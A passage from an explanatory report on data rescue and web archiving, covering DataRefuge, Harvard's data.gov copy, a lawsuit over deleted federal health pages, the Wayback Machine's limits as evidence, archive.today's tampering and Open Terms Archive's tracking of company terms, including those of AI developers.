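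By early February, volunteers at DataRefuge events had downloaded roughly 4 terabytes, according to the Sunlight Foundation's *How Data Refuge works* (2017). Between January and May, they collected more than 400 datasets from 33 agencies at about 50 events, according to a project blog post quoted by Price (2018) in *Data Refuge Project Shares Statistics, Update in New Blog Post*. Margaret Janz wrote the project's post because people kept asking what had happened to the data.

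C&RL News' *Scholarly Communication* reported that most of the events had finished by the end of spring 2017. The organisers saw the problem early and were already planning a lasting network of research libraries that would routinely copy federal data. Penn now labels the project's event pages "historical". When federal data came under threat again in 2025, other groups did most of the rescuing.

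### Harvard's copy of data.gov and the Data Rescue Project

The Harvard Law School Library's Innovation Lab started copying datasets from data.gov, the federal catalogue of public data, before the change of government. It copied about 311,000 of them between November 2024 and January 2025, according to its *Public Data Project*. It published the copy, then 16 terabytes, in February.

The lab keeps the best provenance records of any of these projects. It packages each dataset with the catalogue's description and a digital signature (Library Innovation Lab, *Preserving Public U.S. Federal Data*, 2025). Like a hash, the signature makes changes to a file detectable, and it also identifies who vouched for the file. It cannot prove that the file matches what the agency published, so readers have to trust the lab to have downloaded it faithfully.

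Harvard's Library Innovation Lab promised daily updates when it launched its copy of data.gov, according to Practice Source's *Harvard Law School Library Innovation Lab Announces Launch of Data.gov Archive*. The lab's *Data.gov Archive Search* now gives a total of 311,604 datasets, close to the "over 311,000" of February 2025, although the volume has grown to 17.9 terabytes. The copy is therefore best treated as a record of data.gov in the winter of 2024–25. The lab did not release a search tool until October 2025, eight months after it released the data. By June 2026 it had moved on to other collections, including the Smithsonian's public domain data.

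Data librarians and other volunteers founded the Data Rescue Project in 2025. It began with a shared spreadsheet and now runs a public catalogue of rescued datasets, many of which are stored in other organisations' archives. Each entry gives the copy's location, the volunteer responsible, the rescuer's notes and the download date. The catalogue listed 1,100 datasets in June 2025 and over 2,500 on the project's first anniversary, and it has since reached 3,458 from 105 government offices. These totals include datasets that other groups saved. The volunteer numbers are less useful because the project's own pages give figures from 500 to over 900.

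The Data Rescue Project's volunteers have stayed longer than DataRefuge's did. The project has also had money from the MacArthur Foundation, and many of its members curate data for a living. Even so, its steering committee concluded at a January 2026 meeting that the spreadsheets and manual coordination of the first months were no longer sustainable. According to the project's account of the meeting, the committee decided to prepare rules under which the project could "responsibly grow — or sunset".

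Kellam (2026), one of the founders, said in *Data Rescue as a Social Movement* that most volunteers do this work alongside their regular jobs, which is hard to sustain. Kellam did not think large institutions could simply take over, because they are politically, legally and financially vulnerable themselves. The rescued data can still be useful after the emergency has passed. In 2026 two other groups used it to rebuild a federal mapping portal that emergency planners had relied on.

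### The lawsuit over deleted health pages

On 29 January 2025 the Office of Personnel Management, which oversees the federal workforce, gave agencies two days to remove web content that promoted "gender ideology". Agencies took down thousands of pages of health guidelines and data. Axios' *Judge orders federal health websites restored* (2025) reported that some pages soon came back with no indication of what the agencies had changed. Doctors for America, a nonprofit whose members used the pages to treat patients, sued on 4 February.

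The doctors relied on the Paperwork Reduction Act, which requires agencies to give "adequate notice" before they end or substantially modify a significant information product. The health department's guidelines count web pages as such products. The doctors also argued that the agencies had acted without giving reasons. On 11 February, Judge John Bates of the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia found that the doctors were likely to win on both points (*Order*, 2025). He gave the CDC, the Food and Drug Administration and the health department until 11:59 that night to restore the listed pages as they were on 30 January.

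Archived copies helped the doctors prove what the agencies had removed. The brief filed with Doctors for America's *Proposed Order Granting Temporary Restraining Order* (2025) cited a dated Wayback Machine capture for each of eleven resources and asked the court to accept the captures as reliable (a later section examines how far courts do so). The captures dated from 19 December to 25 January, and the agencies removed the pages around 31 January. An agency could have edited a page between its capture and its removal, and no capture was from the date whose versions Bates ordered restored, so the order depended on the agencies' own files for the exact text.

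The archived copies were good evidence but a poor replacement for working pages. The government's lawyers also relied on the archive, arguing that the doctors had suffered no irreparable harm because they could still read some of the pages on the Wayback Machine. Bates rejected this in a footnote because nothing in the case showed that the Wayback Machine had saved every removed page, and archived pages do not appear in search engines. A doctor could find one only by knowing that the archive existed and that it held the page's old address. Doctors for America's *Reply in Support of Plaintiff's Motion for a Temporary Restraining Order* (2025) added that looking up old versions took too long during a patient's visit.

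Bates's final ruling, the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *Order* (2025) of 2 July, cancelled the memo and the health department's guidance based on it. He then told the doctors and San Francisco, which had joined the case, to list the pages they relied on. The agencies had to undo any removal or substantial change they had made to those pages because of the memo or the guidance, and report to the court every Friday.

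Their first list had 212 entries. Eleven gave only a name or a description, and the government could not identify seven of those, according to the Office of Personnel Management's *Defendants' First Compliance Report* (2025). The list later grew to 222. The agencies had complied for 67 pages by 18 July and 167 by 29 August, and blamed the delay on short staffing and layers of approval. They finished in December, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Defendants' Final Compliance Report* (2025). They left some pages unrestored because they found they had changed them for reasons other than the memo or the guidance.

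The ruling also let the agencies keep disclaimers they had added to the restored pages calling the information "extremely inaccurate". Bates held that the plaintiffs lacked standing to challenge the disclaimers, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Doctors for America v. Office of Personnel Management*. A second group of medical organisations, led by one from Washington State, sued separately and reached a settlement in which the health department agreed to restore more than 100 websites and resources, according to PBS News' *Trump administration agrees to restore federal health data and websites*.

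### Preserving a page and noticing a change

Doctors noticed the missing pages because they needed them at work. Most government pages have few readers who rely on them like this, and a reworded page is harder to spot than a missing one. Becker's Hospital Review's *Court finds HHS wrongly scrubbed agency webpages* reported that agencies republished some of the health pages with certain words removed. A bulk archive may contain evidence of such an edit, but somebody has to compare the captures to find it.

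Crawls at the end of each term also give only a rough date for changes. If a page differs between the 2020 and 2024 crawls, the edit could have happened at almost any time in those four years. The crawls also miss text that is both added and deleted between them, such as the line that EDGI caught the EPA deleting in 2018, which was added after the 2016 crawl. AI companies can revise their documents even faster. A crawl every four years would probably have captured at most one of the four versions of Anthropic's Frontier Compliance Framework.

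The End of Term partners have started to work outside the four-year cycle and are collecting nominations for a US Government Web & Data Archive 2025. More frequent copying would narrow the range of dates in which a page could have changed, though someone would still have to read the copies.

Bulk copying makes up for the gaps in a fixed list like EDGI's, because people can later search an archive for things that seemed unimportant when the crawler saved them. The researchers who traced EDGI's deleted climate terms back to 2008 needed captures made long before those terms became controversial.

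A tracker of AI commitments could copy all of the developers' policy pages every day and have people read only the changes to the documents on its list. If a commitment disappeared from a listed document, the tracker could search the saved pages for it.

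## The Wayback Machine: how far an archived copy can serve as evidence

Many of the people described so far relied on the Wayback Machine. EDGI's tracker links to it, the doctors who sued over deleted health pages cited eleven captures from it, and Zhu recovered some old safety frameworks through it. The Internet Archive opened the service to the public in 2001, and it passed one trillion saved pages in October 2025. A capture is only what one program received from a website at one moment, and several things can go wrong before someone cites it.

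### Making a capture and replaying it

The Internet Archive runs its own crawlers, which work through long lists of sites. One broad crawl took from January 2015 to July 2016. Partners such as Archive Team contribute their own crawls, and since 2013 anyone has been able to save a single page with the Archive's Save Page Now form. Some sites are on several crawl lists and others on none, so the gap between two captures of a page can be minutes or years. A tracker that needs a capture on a particular day has to request it.

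The address of each capture contains its time to the second. *Understanding Web Archiving Services and Their (Mis)Use on Social Media* (2018) gives the example of Google's home page, where the digits 20100205062719 mean 5 February 2010 at 06:27:19 UTC. That time applies only to the page's main file. Most web pages also load images, style sheets and scripts from separate files, which a crawler may fetch at another time or miss. When someone opens the capture, the Wayback Machine fills in these parts with the copies it holds from the nearest dates, so the reader may see a combination that was never online. *Caching HTTP 404 Responses Eliminates Unnecessary Archival Replay Requests* (2022) calls this a "temporal violation".

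Replayed archive pages often differ from the originals. *Right HTML, Wrong JSON* (2023), a paper on replay failures, cites an earlier study titled "Only One Out of Five Archived Web Pages Existed as Presented". A missing image is enough to make a page fail that test, so the figure overstates the risk to a policy's wording, which is usually in the main file. The risk is greater on newer sites where the main file is almost empty and a script fetches the text afterwards. The replay can then combine the main file from one date with text from another, and a tracker would assign the wording to the wrong date. A PDF avoids this problem because it is a single file, and developers publish many of their safety frameworks as PDFs.

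Even a complete capture records only what the site sent to a crawler. Sites can send different text to visitors in different countries, or to visitors who have logged in.

### Changing what a reader sees

In 2017 the security researchers Lerner, Kohno and Roesner showed that outsiders could influence how some pages in the Wayback Machine appeared without breaking into the archive or altering a stored file. When reassembled, these pages requested a part that the archive had never saved, or loaded something from the live web, and whoever controlled that part could influence what appeared on the screen. *Archive Assisted Archival Fixity Verification Framework* (2019), which summarises the study, notes that the three researchers also proposed defences for archives and website publishers.

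The Internet Archive has since made this kind of manipulation harder. In October 2017 it added a panel that lists the capture time of every part of a page, so a reader can see when a script is years newer than the text around it. The Wayback Machine now also instructs browsers to block most live web content when they display an archived page. A tracker can avoid most of the remaining risk by working from the page's stored main file, which the Wayback Machine will supply without its toolbar and rewritten links.

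### Rebuilding a document's history

In *Privacy Policies over Time*, Amos, Acar and colleagues (2020) used the Wayback Machine to collect 1,071,488 English-language privacy policies from more than 130,000 websites. They started with sites that had ranked among the 100,000 most popular at some point between 2009 and 2019. For each half-year, their program opened the archived homepage closest to the middle of the period, looked for a link whose text suggested a privacy policy, and downloaded the archived page it linked to. The program skipped a homepage if the Wayback Machine redirected it to a capture from a different half-year, and it blocked every request to the live web.

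Only 24% of the 5.2 million archived homepages yielded a policy. The program found no policy link on 44.7% of them. The team checked 100 of these by hand and found that the program had missed a link on only four. Another 5.2% of the homepages had a link, but the Wayback Machine held no copy of the policy from that half-year. The success rate ranged from 37% for the 10,000 most popular sites to under 10% for sites with no recorded rank in the top million. Some of this difference may be because less popular sites were less likely to have a policy.

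The team then trained a classifier on hand-labelled documents to remove pages that were not policies. The classifier rejected about 17% of the downloads. In a test on other labelled documents, 98% of those it accepted were policies.

Using this collection, Amos and colleagues found that the median policy grew from 876 words in early 2009 to 1,522 in late 2019, and that updates peaked in 2018, when the EU's data protection law, the GDPR, took effect. They counted an update only if two consecutive versions were at most 95% similar. That threshold is sensible for measuring broad trends, but it would not work for tracking commitments, because changing one "will" to "may" in a 1,522-word policy would leave the two versions more than 99% similar.

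Tao, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *A Longitudinal Measurement of Privacy Policy Evolution for Large Language Models*, studied far fewer documents and read every change. Their collection covers 11 AI companies in five countries up to August 2025, with 74 versions of privacy policies (22 from OpenAI and 13 from Anthropic) and 115 supplementary documents. For Google and Meta, they collected only documents about AI services and left out the main policies, which cover each company's whole business.

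They first had to find each policy's old address. OpenAI had moved its privacy policy from its API folder to a general policies folder, so a search for the current address would have missed the earlier versions. The team found the old address in the Wayback Machine's site map, which shows the pages it has saved from a domain. *PolicyLR* (2024), a study of mobile apps' privacy policies, also reports that several current addresses had not existed in 2017, so the researchers had to search archived homepages by hand for the old ones.

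Next, Tao and colleagues used a program called Waybackpack to download the captures of each address and the time of each capture. If a download failed, the program tried again up to three times, five seconds apart. The team then checked every file and discarded the failed captures. Without that check, a saved error message would look as if the company had deleted its entire policy.

Most of the remaining captures were copies of the same text. The team extracted the wording, removed footers and other page elements, and kept only the first capture of each distinct version. That capture was made after the change, sometimes months after. The change happened between it and the last capture of the previous version, so a tracker should keep the date of that last capture too, even if it discards the file.

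To compare versions, the team's software ignored identical sentences and matched each remaining old sentence with the most similar new one. If the two were more than 50% alike, it recorded a modification. Otherwise, it recorded a deletion. It recorded leftover new sentences as additions. Two of the researchers sorted the resulting 3,463 edits by subject, such as data collection or users' rights, and agreed on 92.8% of them.

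That figure does not measure how often two readers would agree that an edit weakened a promise, which is harder to judge. For example, Mistral once wrote that it used "best practices" to filter personal information out of its data, and later changed this to "good practices". Readers can easily classify the topic of the sentence, but they could disagree about whether the company now promises less, even though "best" sets a standard that "good" does not.

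### Missing pages and missing months

These methods work only on pages that somebody saved. *FP-Radar* (2021), which traced old scripts through the Wayback Machine, explains that the service crawls less popular sites less often and does not fully run the scripts on a page. Crawlers also miss pages that no other page links to. They cannot log in or fill in forms, so they miss the security and compliance reports that many companies share only through a login or request form. A company may therefore have published a document even if the Wayback Machine has no copy of it.

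Site owners can also keep their pages out of the Wayback Machine. Until 2017 a site could hide its archived pages, including old ones, by adding an instruction to its robots.txt file. The Internet Archive now largely ignores that file, but it still considers direct requests from owners, and granting one can remove captures made years earlier. Archiveteam's *List of websites excluded from the Wayback Machine*, which volunteers last revised in August 2026, records the known cases. If the Archive granted such a request from an AI developer, the public would lose its main source for the company's old promises.

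Many news publishers have recently blocked the service because they fear that AI companies will use archived copies of their articles as training data. By April 2026, 23 major news sites were blocking the Archive's crawler, according to an Originality AI analysis in WIRED's *The Internet's Most Powerful Archiving Tool Is in Peril* (2026). The Guardian lets the crawler in but filters its articles out of the public interface. By June, 340 local news outlets were limiting the Archive, according to Techdirt's *340 Local News Outlets Now Blocking The Internet Archive* (2026). Mark Graham, the director of the Wayback Machine, responded to the publishers in Techdirt's *Preserving The Web Is Not The Problem. Losing It Is* (2026). The blocks do not affect developers' own policy pages, but a tracker often needs news stories to establish what a company told reporters about a change.

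The service has also broken down. On 9 October 2024 attackers took the Internet Archive offline by flooding it with traffic, shortly after a separate breach had exposed the records of 31 million user accounts. The Wayback Machine returned on 14 October, but people could only read existing captures. Nobody could save a page with Save Page Now until 4 November, almost four weeks after the attack.

A second failure drew less notice at the time. Deck and Tameez (2025), in *The Wayback Machine's snapshots of news homepages plummet after a "breakdown" in archiving projects*, counted captures of 100 major news homepages. They found 1.2 million between 1 January and 15 May 2025 but only 148,628 between 17 May and 1 October, a fall of 87%. That still averages about eleven captures a day per site, but some sites had far fewer. Captures of the Kyiv Post fell from 85 a day to one, according to an extract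 on Briefly. Gizmodo reported that Graham had confirmed a breakdown in "some specific archiving projects". Deck and Tameez published their count in October, five months after the fall began, so a tracker that relied on the Archive's crawlers might not have known that its coverage had fallen.

As of late 2026, the Wayback Machine is online and still adding pages. One nonprofit still runs it, with revenue of about $27 million in 2024. *My Journey Through San Francisco's Internet Archive* (Hew-Low, 2026) describes the Archive as a physical place built by one person, its founder Brewster Kahle.

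### What US courts accept

Under Rule 901 of the Federal Rules of Evidence, anyone who offers a document in court must produce enough evidence for a jury to find that it is what they say it is. In an early case, from 2004, the satellite company EchoStar offered Wayback Machine captures of a Polish broadcaster's website. A magistrate judge was willing to admit them with a sworn statement from an Internet Archive employee, but the trial judge found the statement inadequate and excluded the captures.

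Courts have since become more receptive. In 2018 the federal appeals court in New York upheld the use of captures in a computer-crime prosecution, *United States v. Gasperini*. An Internet Archive office manager had explained to the jury how the service worked and compared the printouts with the Archive's own copies. A live witness is not always necessary, because since December 2017 Rule 902 has allowed a qualified person to certify in writing that a system produces accurate records, or that a digital copy matches the original, which people usually establish by comparing hashes.

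Some judges accept captures without such support by taking "judicial notice" of them, which means treating their accuracy as beyond reasonable dispute. The federal appeals court that covers Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi rejected this in 2022, in *Weinhoffer v. Davie Shoring*. It held that the accuracy of a private internet archive could reasonably be questioned.

These rulings decide whether a jury may see a capture, but the other side can still dispute what it proves. An Archive employee can confirm that a printout matches the Archive's record, but no one there saw the company's live website that day. *Archive Assisted Archival Fixity Verification Framework* cites a legal commentator who considered it unsettled whether an archived page counts as a duplicate of the original. California's Attorney General, who enforces the state's law on safety frameworks, could demand the company's own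 files instead. Journalists and volunteers have no such power, so the archived copy may be their only evidence.

### Wikipedia's break with archive.today

A court can question the Internet Archive's staff, but it would have trouble finding anyone to question about archive.today, a separate service whose operator is anonymous. Since 2012 the site has saved pages on request, including script-heavy ones that the Wayback Machine handles badly. By early 2026 English Wikipedia had almost 700,000 links to it.

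In January 2026 the operator of archive.today added code to its CAPTCHA page that made visitors' browsers send repeated requests to a small blog, whose author had investigated who ran the archive. *English Wikipedia deprecates archive.today after DDoS against blog, altered content* (Mitchsavl, 2026) reports that on 7 February editors opened a formal discussion about whether to keep links to the archive. Some did not want to send readers to a site that ran hostile code. The main objection to removing the links was that Wikipedia would lose many sources that survived only there.

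On 18 February evidence emerged that the operator had altered some of the archived pages, replacing an alias the operator used with the blogger's name. Two days later the discussion among more than 200 editors closed with a consensus to stop using archive.today, remove the links and eventually blacklist the site. heise's *Hundreds of thousands of links* reports that the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, had said it would step in if the editors could not agree.

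One reader commented on Mitchsavl's article that a single case, in unusual circumstances, did not show that the operator tampered with archived pages in general. The evidence did cover only a few pages, but the operator has saved hundreds of millions, and a reader looking at any one of them cannot tell whether the operator has changed it. An editor replied by pointing to copies of the altered pages that had been saved elsewhere. The operator later changed at least one page back to what appears to be its original text, so without those copies editors would have had little to show anyone who doubted the tampering.

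### Proof that does not depend on one archive

A hash lets readers check that a file has not changed, but they still have to trust the tracker about the date, because a dishonest tracker could compute a hash today and claim it was a year old. To provide independent evidence of the date, the tracker can send the hash to a timestamping authority, which adds the time, signs the two together and returns the result as a trusted timestamp. Anyone can later check the signature against the authority's public certificate. The authority never receives the file, and the tracker cannot backdate the timestamp without the authority's help. Under EU law, courts presume that the date on a "qualified" timestamp is accurate.

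A forger can timestamp a forgery, so the tracker still needs a second copy made by an unconnected party. If the tracker and the Wayback Machine save the same text of a safety framework on the same afternoon, a sceptic who disputes the text would have to believe that both had falsified it in the same way.

Both parties must have fetched the page from the company's own site, because users can copy a page from the Wayback Machine into archive.today, or the reverse, which creates a second copy without adding evidence about the original. For web pages, the comparison has to use the extracted text. *Archive Assisted Archival Fixity Verification Framework* proposes depositing the hashes in several archives, so that the archive holding a page would no longer be the only source of proof that the page is unchanged.

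A second copy of a page can be hard to find years later. *Memento* (2009) proposed a shared protocol that would let software search many archives for a page as it stood on a given date, so that users would not have to search each one separately. Los Alamos National Laboratory closed its Memento project in September 2025 for lack of money. Archives can also go offline. WebCite, which scholars used to preserve the web pages they cited, was unavailable from October 2021 to June 2023 and no longer accepts new pages. A tracker is safer if it keeps its own copy of each page and, on the day of capture, lists where every other copy is held.

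## Open Terms Archive: recording every version of companies' terms

Open Terms Archive is a free software project that began inside the French foreign ministry. It downloads a chosen list of terms of service, privacy policies and similar documents several times a day and publishes every new version. Researchers who studied privacy policies through the Wayback Machine, by contrast, had to reconstruct each document's history years later from whatever captures existed. Two older projects, TOSBack and Terms of Service; Didn't Read, had already tried parts of what Open Terms Archive does, and both ended up relying on its data.

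### TOSBack and Terms of Service; Didn't Read

In early 2009 Facebook changed its terms of use, and many users feared that it had claimed the right to use their content indefinitely. After they protested, the company said it would restore the old terms. That June the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a US digital rights group, launched TOSBack to track more than three dozen policies from Facebook, Google, eBay and others. TOSBack showed each change beside the old text, with additions and deletions highlighted, according to EFF's announcement. The list soon reached 58 policies, according to York University's *EFF Launches TOSBack, a Tool for Tracking Terms of Service Agreements*.

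TOSBack left readers to work out what a change meant. Plagiarism Today's *EFF Announces TOS Tracker* praised the site but warned that it would be little help when a company completely rewrote its terms, as Google had recently done for Blogger.

The foundation then rebuilt the tool around Git, which programmers use to keep every past version of a file, according to pde's *tosback2*, the code repository for the new version. The Internet Society, a nonprofit that promotes the internet's development, joined the effort. The project ran on an underpowered server and had no permanent home or long-term funding, according to notes from an Internet Identity Workshop session, IIW's *TosBack 2 / Terms of Service + Privacy Policies Archiving + Analysis*. The project needed skilled volunteers but could not depend on them to get it started. Someone at the session suggested asking law students to comment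 on policy changes.

Jimm Stout, a member of Terms of Service; Didn't Read (ToS;DR), maintained a third version of TOSBack, according to ToS;DR's *What is ToSBack?*. ToS;DR now lists Stout among its past members. In October 2020 TOSBack switched to changes recorded by Open Terms Archive, which calls TOSBack an "ancestor". The public store behind that feed was last updated in May 2021, according to a 2024 record in Ecosyste.ms' *OpenCollective*. Open Terms Archive also imported TOSBack's list of documents into a volunteer collection that now covers 322 services and 683 documents.

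Terms of Service; Didn't Read (ToS;DR) interprets companies' terms, which TOSBack had left its readers to do. Hugo Roy, Michiel de Jong and Jan-Christoph Borchardt founded it in June 2012. Volunteers pick out phrases that affect users, restate them in plain language and label each one good, bad, neutral or a "blocker", according to the case study *Terms of Service Ratings*. Each labelled phrase gets a score from 1 to 10, and software averages the scores into a class from A (best) to E, according to ToS;DR's *About Us* page. Browser extensions show a site's class to its visitors.

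An average can hide the clause that matters most. If 10 is the best score, a service with nine clauses at 8 and one at 1 averages 7.3, not far below the 8 it would average without the bad clause. The result also depends on which clauses the volunteers have reviewed so far, and many services have no class because too few people have read their terms.

ToS;DR's program for fetching documents kept them in a private database and suffered from "lack of maintenance", according to NLnet's *TOS;DR OTA backend*. NLnet, a Dutch foundation, funded work from October 2022 to October 2024 to replace that program with Open Terms Archive's public data. ToS;DR now uses Open Terms Archive to track the documents it reviews. Because the versions are public, readers can see which text ToS;DR graded.

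### Who runs and pays for it

Open Terms Archive has published data since 2020. According to a Wired article quoted in its *Press Review*, Henri Verdier, then France's ambassador for digital affairs, developed the project, and it covered more than 100 companies by April 2021. A collective now publishes it, and its *Legal notice* names Matti Schneider as director of publication. Funders pay for the core team's time and the servers, and dozens of volunteers contribute code and documents.

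Some of Open Terms Archive's funding came from a European Commission programme, through NLnet. Open Terms Archive says on its site that it is looking for funding "to expand usage and ensure the sustainability" of the work. Its public donations page on Open Collective lists about €4,000 raised and €904 left, with the Tides Foundation as the main donor. The page covers only money given through that platform, so the full budget is larger, but public donations clearly don't pay for the project.

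### From a declaration to a memo

A contributor starts by writing a declaration, a short file that tells the program what to fetch. Here is one for an invented company, in the format that Open Terms Archive uses:

```
{
  "name": "ExampleAI",
  "documents": {
    "Privacy Policy": {
      "fetch": "(web address of the policy)",
      "select": "body > article > .main_content"
    }
  }
}
```

The "fetch" line gives the document's address. The "select" line specifies which part of the page to keep, here the block labelled `main_content` inside the article. The program removes everything else, including menus, banners and the date in the footer, before comparing the text with the last version.

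If the text differs, the program records a new version with the date and time. Anyone can view the diff, download the whole history or subscribe to a feed of changes. The project stores the versions in Git, as TOSBack did. Git identifies each version by a hash computed partly from the previous version's hash, so altering an old text would change every later hash, and anyone with an earlier copy of the record could notice. The dates come from the project's own computers, so proving them would still require a trusted timestamp.

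The last step is a memo, in which a person explains a notable change. On 28 December 2025, for example, the archive recorded a new version of Facebook's privacy policy. In Open Terms Archive's *Memos*, Saumyaa Naidu found that Meta had brought its generative-AI features under the policy. Meta would now collect people's prompts and the AI's responses and use them to personalise content and advertising. It had also added AI development as a purpose for which it could use people's posts, comments and audio. It had removed a statement that it would not share identifying details, such as a username, with third parties unless the user had put them in a message to the AI.

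Under Zhu's codebook, the new purpose would probably count as a change of scope and the deleted statement as a removed commitment. Naidu's memo links to the diff, so readers can check its account, but it does not classify the changes or show whether the deleted statement moved to another Meta page.

The date is also uncertain. Naidu wrote a nearly identical memo about Instagram's policy, dated 16 December. Either Meta updated the two pages twelve days apart or the program recorded one of the updates late.

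Three people wrote the 20 memos on changes between late November 2025 and early February 2026, and one of them wrote 12. The memos vary widely in importance. One reports that Starlink, the satellite internet company, now lets outside partners train AI models on customers' personal information unless the customers opt out. Starlink also dropped a statement that it did not knowingly sell user information. The memo's author, tam kien duong, wrote that this leaves open whether the company now does so. Another reports that Pinterest replaced pharmacies with casinos in a list of advertisers it bars in Qatar and Saudi Arabia.

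None of the 20 memos covers the terms of a company whose main product is a chatbot. The memos also have no scale for how much a change matters, and some contain more political background than analysis of the text. They work well as leads, but they can't be combined into a measure of whether companies' promises are getting weaker. Open Terms Archive also lists an outside service, Terms Watch, which publishes AI-generated summaries of the recorded changes. Such a service could cover far more edits than three writers can, though readers would still need to check a summary against the diff before relying on it.

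### Why captures break and who repairs them

If the invented company redesigns its website and renames the block `main_content` to `legal_text`, the "select" line no longer matches anything, so the program has no text to record even though the policy has not changed. The same happens if the company moves the policy to a new address. Someone then has to open the new page, find the right block and correct the declaration.

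Open Terms Archive relies largely on volunteers to repair failing declarations. Its collection pages list "Restore failing terms" among the ways to help, and the guidance in its *Generative AI services* invites outsiders to correct existing declarations. Until someone makes the repair, the document's history has a gap. If the company revised the policy during the gap, the archive will give the revision the date of the repair.

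A declaration that captures only part of a policy is worse than one that fails completely, because nothing appears to be wrong. If the redesign splits the policy into two blocks and the "select" line catches only the first, the diff will make it look as if the company deleted half its policy. When a volunteer fixes the line, the next diff will make it look as if the company restored the text. A tracker that counted changes automatically would record two large revisions when there had been none. Storing the page as the program received it, alongside the extracted text, lets someone extract the text again. *Dataset PGAv2* (Katzenbach, Dergacheva and colleagues, 2023), which describes a platform-policy dataset built with the archive's software, reports that the software stores such snapshots.

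This maintenance takes time even when companies don't change their policies, and the work grows with the number of documents tracked. The notes on TOSBack's second version had already described every policy as a "unique snowflake".

### The generative-AI collections

Open Terms Archive divides its documents into collections, each with its own maintainers, languages and legal jurisdictions. In September 2023 the law clinic at Sciences Po, a university in Paris, started a collection for generative-AI services. The clinic wanted to assess how far these services complied with draft AI regulations, and how their terms changed as the drafts did. Its students and staff were doing roughly what someone at the TOSBack workshop had suggested.

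The program checked each document twice a day. Open Terms Archive's *GenAI — September 2, 2024 dataset* (2024) held every version the program had found online from 19 providers since October 2023. A year later, Open Terms Archive listed 40 services and 122 documents in the collection, which was still under the clinic's name.

When the research project ended, volunteers took over and opened the collection to anyone who wanted to contribute. It reached 48 services and 141 documents, but tracking ended on 1 December 2025, according to the page kept by Open Terms Archive. No reason is listed there, and the page still includes an invitation to restore failing terms.

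A replacement had started on 11 November. According to Open Terms Archive, it follows the major providers under EU jurisdiction, with 12 services and 56 documents. It covers fewer services than the old collection but more documents for each, nearly five compared with about three. At least 36 services from the old collection are not in the new one, so their histories stop in December 2025 unless another collection follows them.

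The server also moved, from London to Bremen, Germany. The first collection was meant to record the terms that apply in the EU, but a program running in London may sometimes have received the British version of a page. Regional differences are common enough that the archive keeps separate collections of the largest platforms' terms for the United States, Britain, Ireland, Australia and Canada. In January 2026 it recorded TikTok moving American users from its global terms to a separate US version, after its US business was transferred to a new company.

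Other collections have also ended. One on social media in the French elections stopped in September 2022, and one on online marketplaces and similar intermediaries, which had covered 208 services, stopped in August 2024. Collections built for a particular study or event tend to last about as long as the people behind them are working on it. The closures did less damage because the project publishes its data as it goes, so anyone can still look up what an AI company's terms said in 2024. The two generative-AI collections also overlapped for 20 days, so researchers can compare the records for any provider in both and check that one continues from the other.

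### Regulators, journalists and the Platform Governance Archive

In June 2025 the French foreign ministry welcomed the European Commission's decision to use Open Terms Archive to monitor the terms of very large online platforms, which face the strictest duties under EU law. Ground News' *The European Commission Relies on Open Terms Archives* (2025) reproduces part of the ministry's statement. Regulators can demand documents from companies, but with a public record they can look up an old version without asking, and others can check what they found.

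During the 2022 French presidential election, Reset.tech, a nonprofit that works on online harms, used the archive to alert disinformation researchers within 48 hours whenever one of the five largest social media platforms in France changed a relevant rule. The researchers learned in advance that YouTube was ending its Trusted Flagger programme, through which individuals reported harmful content, according to Open Terms Archive's *Impact on mis- and disinformation*. Journalists drew on the project's work when Meta rewrote its hate speech rules in January 2025, and the French weekly Le Canard enchaîné quoted Schneider on what the new rules allowed.

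Academics at the University of Bremen run the Platform Governance Archive, the most sustained research use of Open Terms Archive. Its first dataset reconstructed the policies of Facebook, YouTube, Twitter and Instagram. It has since worked with Open Terms Archive, whose program captures the documents daily, while the researchers choose and curate them. That collection now covers 22 social media services, and the archive has added a dataset on generative-AI providers.

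The Bremen team also publishes briefings, several of them on AI companies. One from June 2026 reported that DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, held outside developers responsible for their users' compliance. Another from the same day reported that WeChat had dropped the word "permanent" from its promise to delete data.

In July the team covered Anthropic's new privacy policy, which took effect on 8 July. Some users of its chatbot Claude may now have to provide a scan of their passport or driving licence, a selfie and a template of their facial geometry. *Anthropic's new privacy policy collects biometric data from flagged Claude users* (Constantin, 2026) had already reported the change on 22 June, ten days before the Bremen overview.

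The press coverage also contained a company statement that an archive of terms would have missed. According to SC Media's *Anthropic updates privacy policy to require government ID for some users* (2026), the policy allows requests for government ID "in certain circumstances". A company spokesperson, Michael Aciman, said the requests would apply only to a small group of users whose accounts Anthropic had flagged but not banned, so that these users could appeal. If the policy's wording is as broad as that summary suggests, the narrower limit depends on a statement to reporters, which Anthropic could abandon without editing the policy. To hold the company to that limit, a tracker has to save the statement too.

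### Using it for safety frameworks

Open Terms Archive collects the rules that companies set for users, developers, sellers and advertisers. Some of these rules contain AI commitments, such as a promise not to train on customers' conversations. The collections do not include safety frameworks or system cards unless a contributor declares them. The project has sought funding to preserve the systemic risk reports that very large platforms publish, which would be its closest equivalent to system cards.

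Adding the safety frameworks of twelve developers would take about a dozen declarations, which is little work compared with the 141 documents that the first generative-AI collection had reached. But many frameworks are PDFs, and a developer may publish a new version as a new file at a new address. A program that watched only the old file would download the same text twice a day and miss the new version. The tracker would also have to watch the page that links to the framework, and someone would have to update the declaration when the link changes.

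System cards are harder to track because developers usually write a new one for each model. Comparing versions at a single address would catch edits to one card, but it would miss a promise that appears in one model's card but not the next. To find that, a person has to compare the two cards section by section and decide whether the developer dropped the promise or it never applied to the new model.

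## The Midas Project: a nonprofit that tracks AI safety pledges

The Midas Project, a US nonprofit founded in early 2024, checks whether the leading AI developers follow their safety frameworks by comparing each framework with the system card for each new model. Software can detect edits to a framework, but a person has to make this comparison. The Midas Project also campaigns against some of these developers, and in 2025 OpenAI served it with a subpoena.

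### A campaign group that keeps records

The founder, Tyler Johnston, came from animal advocacy, where groups such as The Humane League had pushed nearly all large US food companies to promise to stop using eggs from caged hens, mainly by threatening to show customers which companies fell short. In its launch post, The Midas Project proposed to put the same pressure on AI companies that lagged on safety. Its first target was Cognition, a start-up with an autonomous coding agent called Devin. The group could not find a safety policy from Cognition, and the company did not answer its emails.

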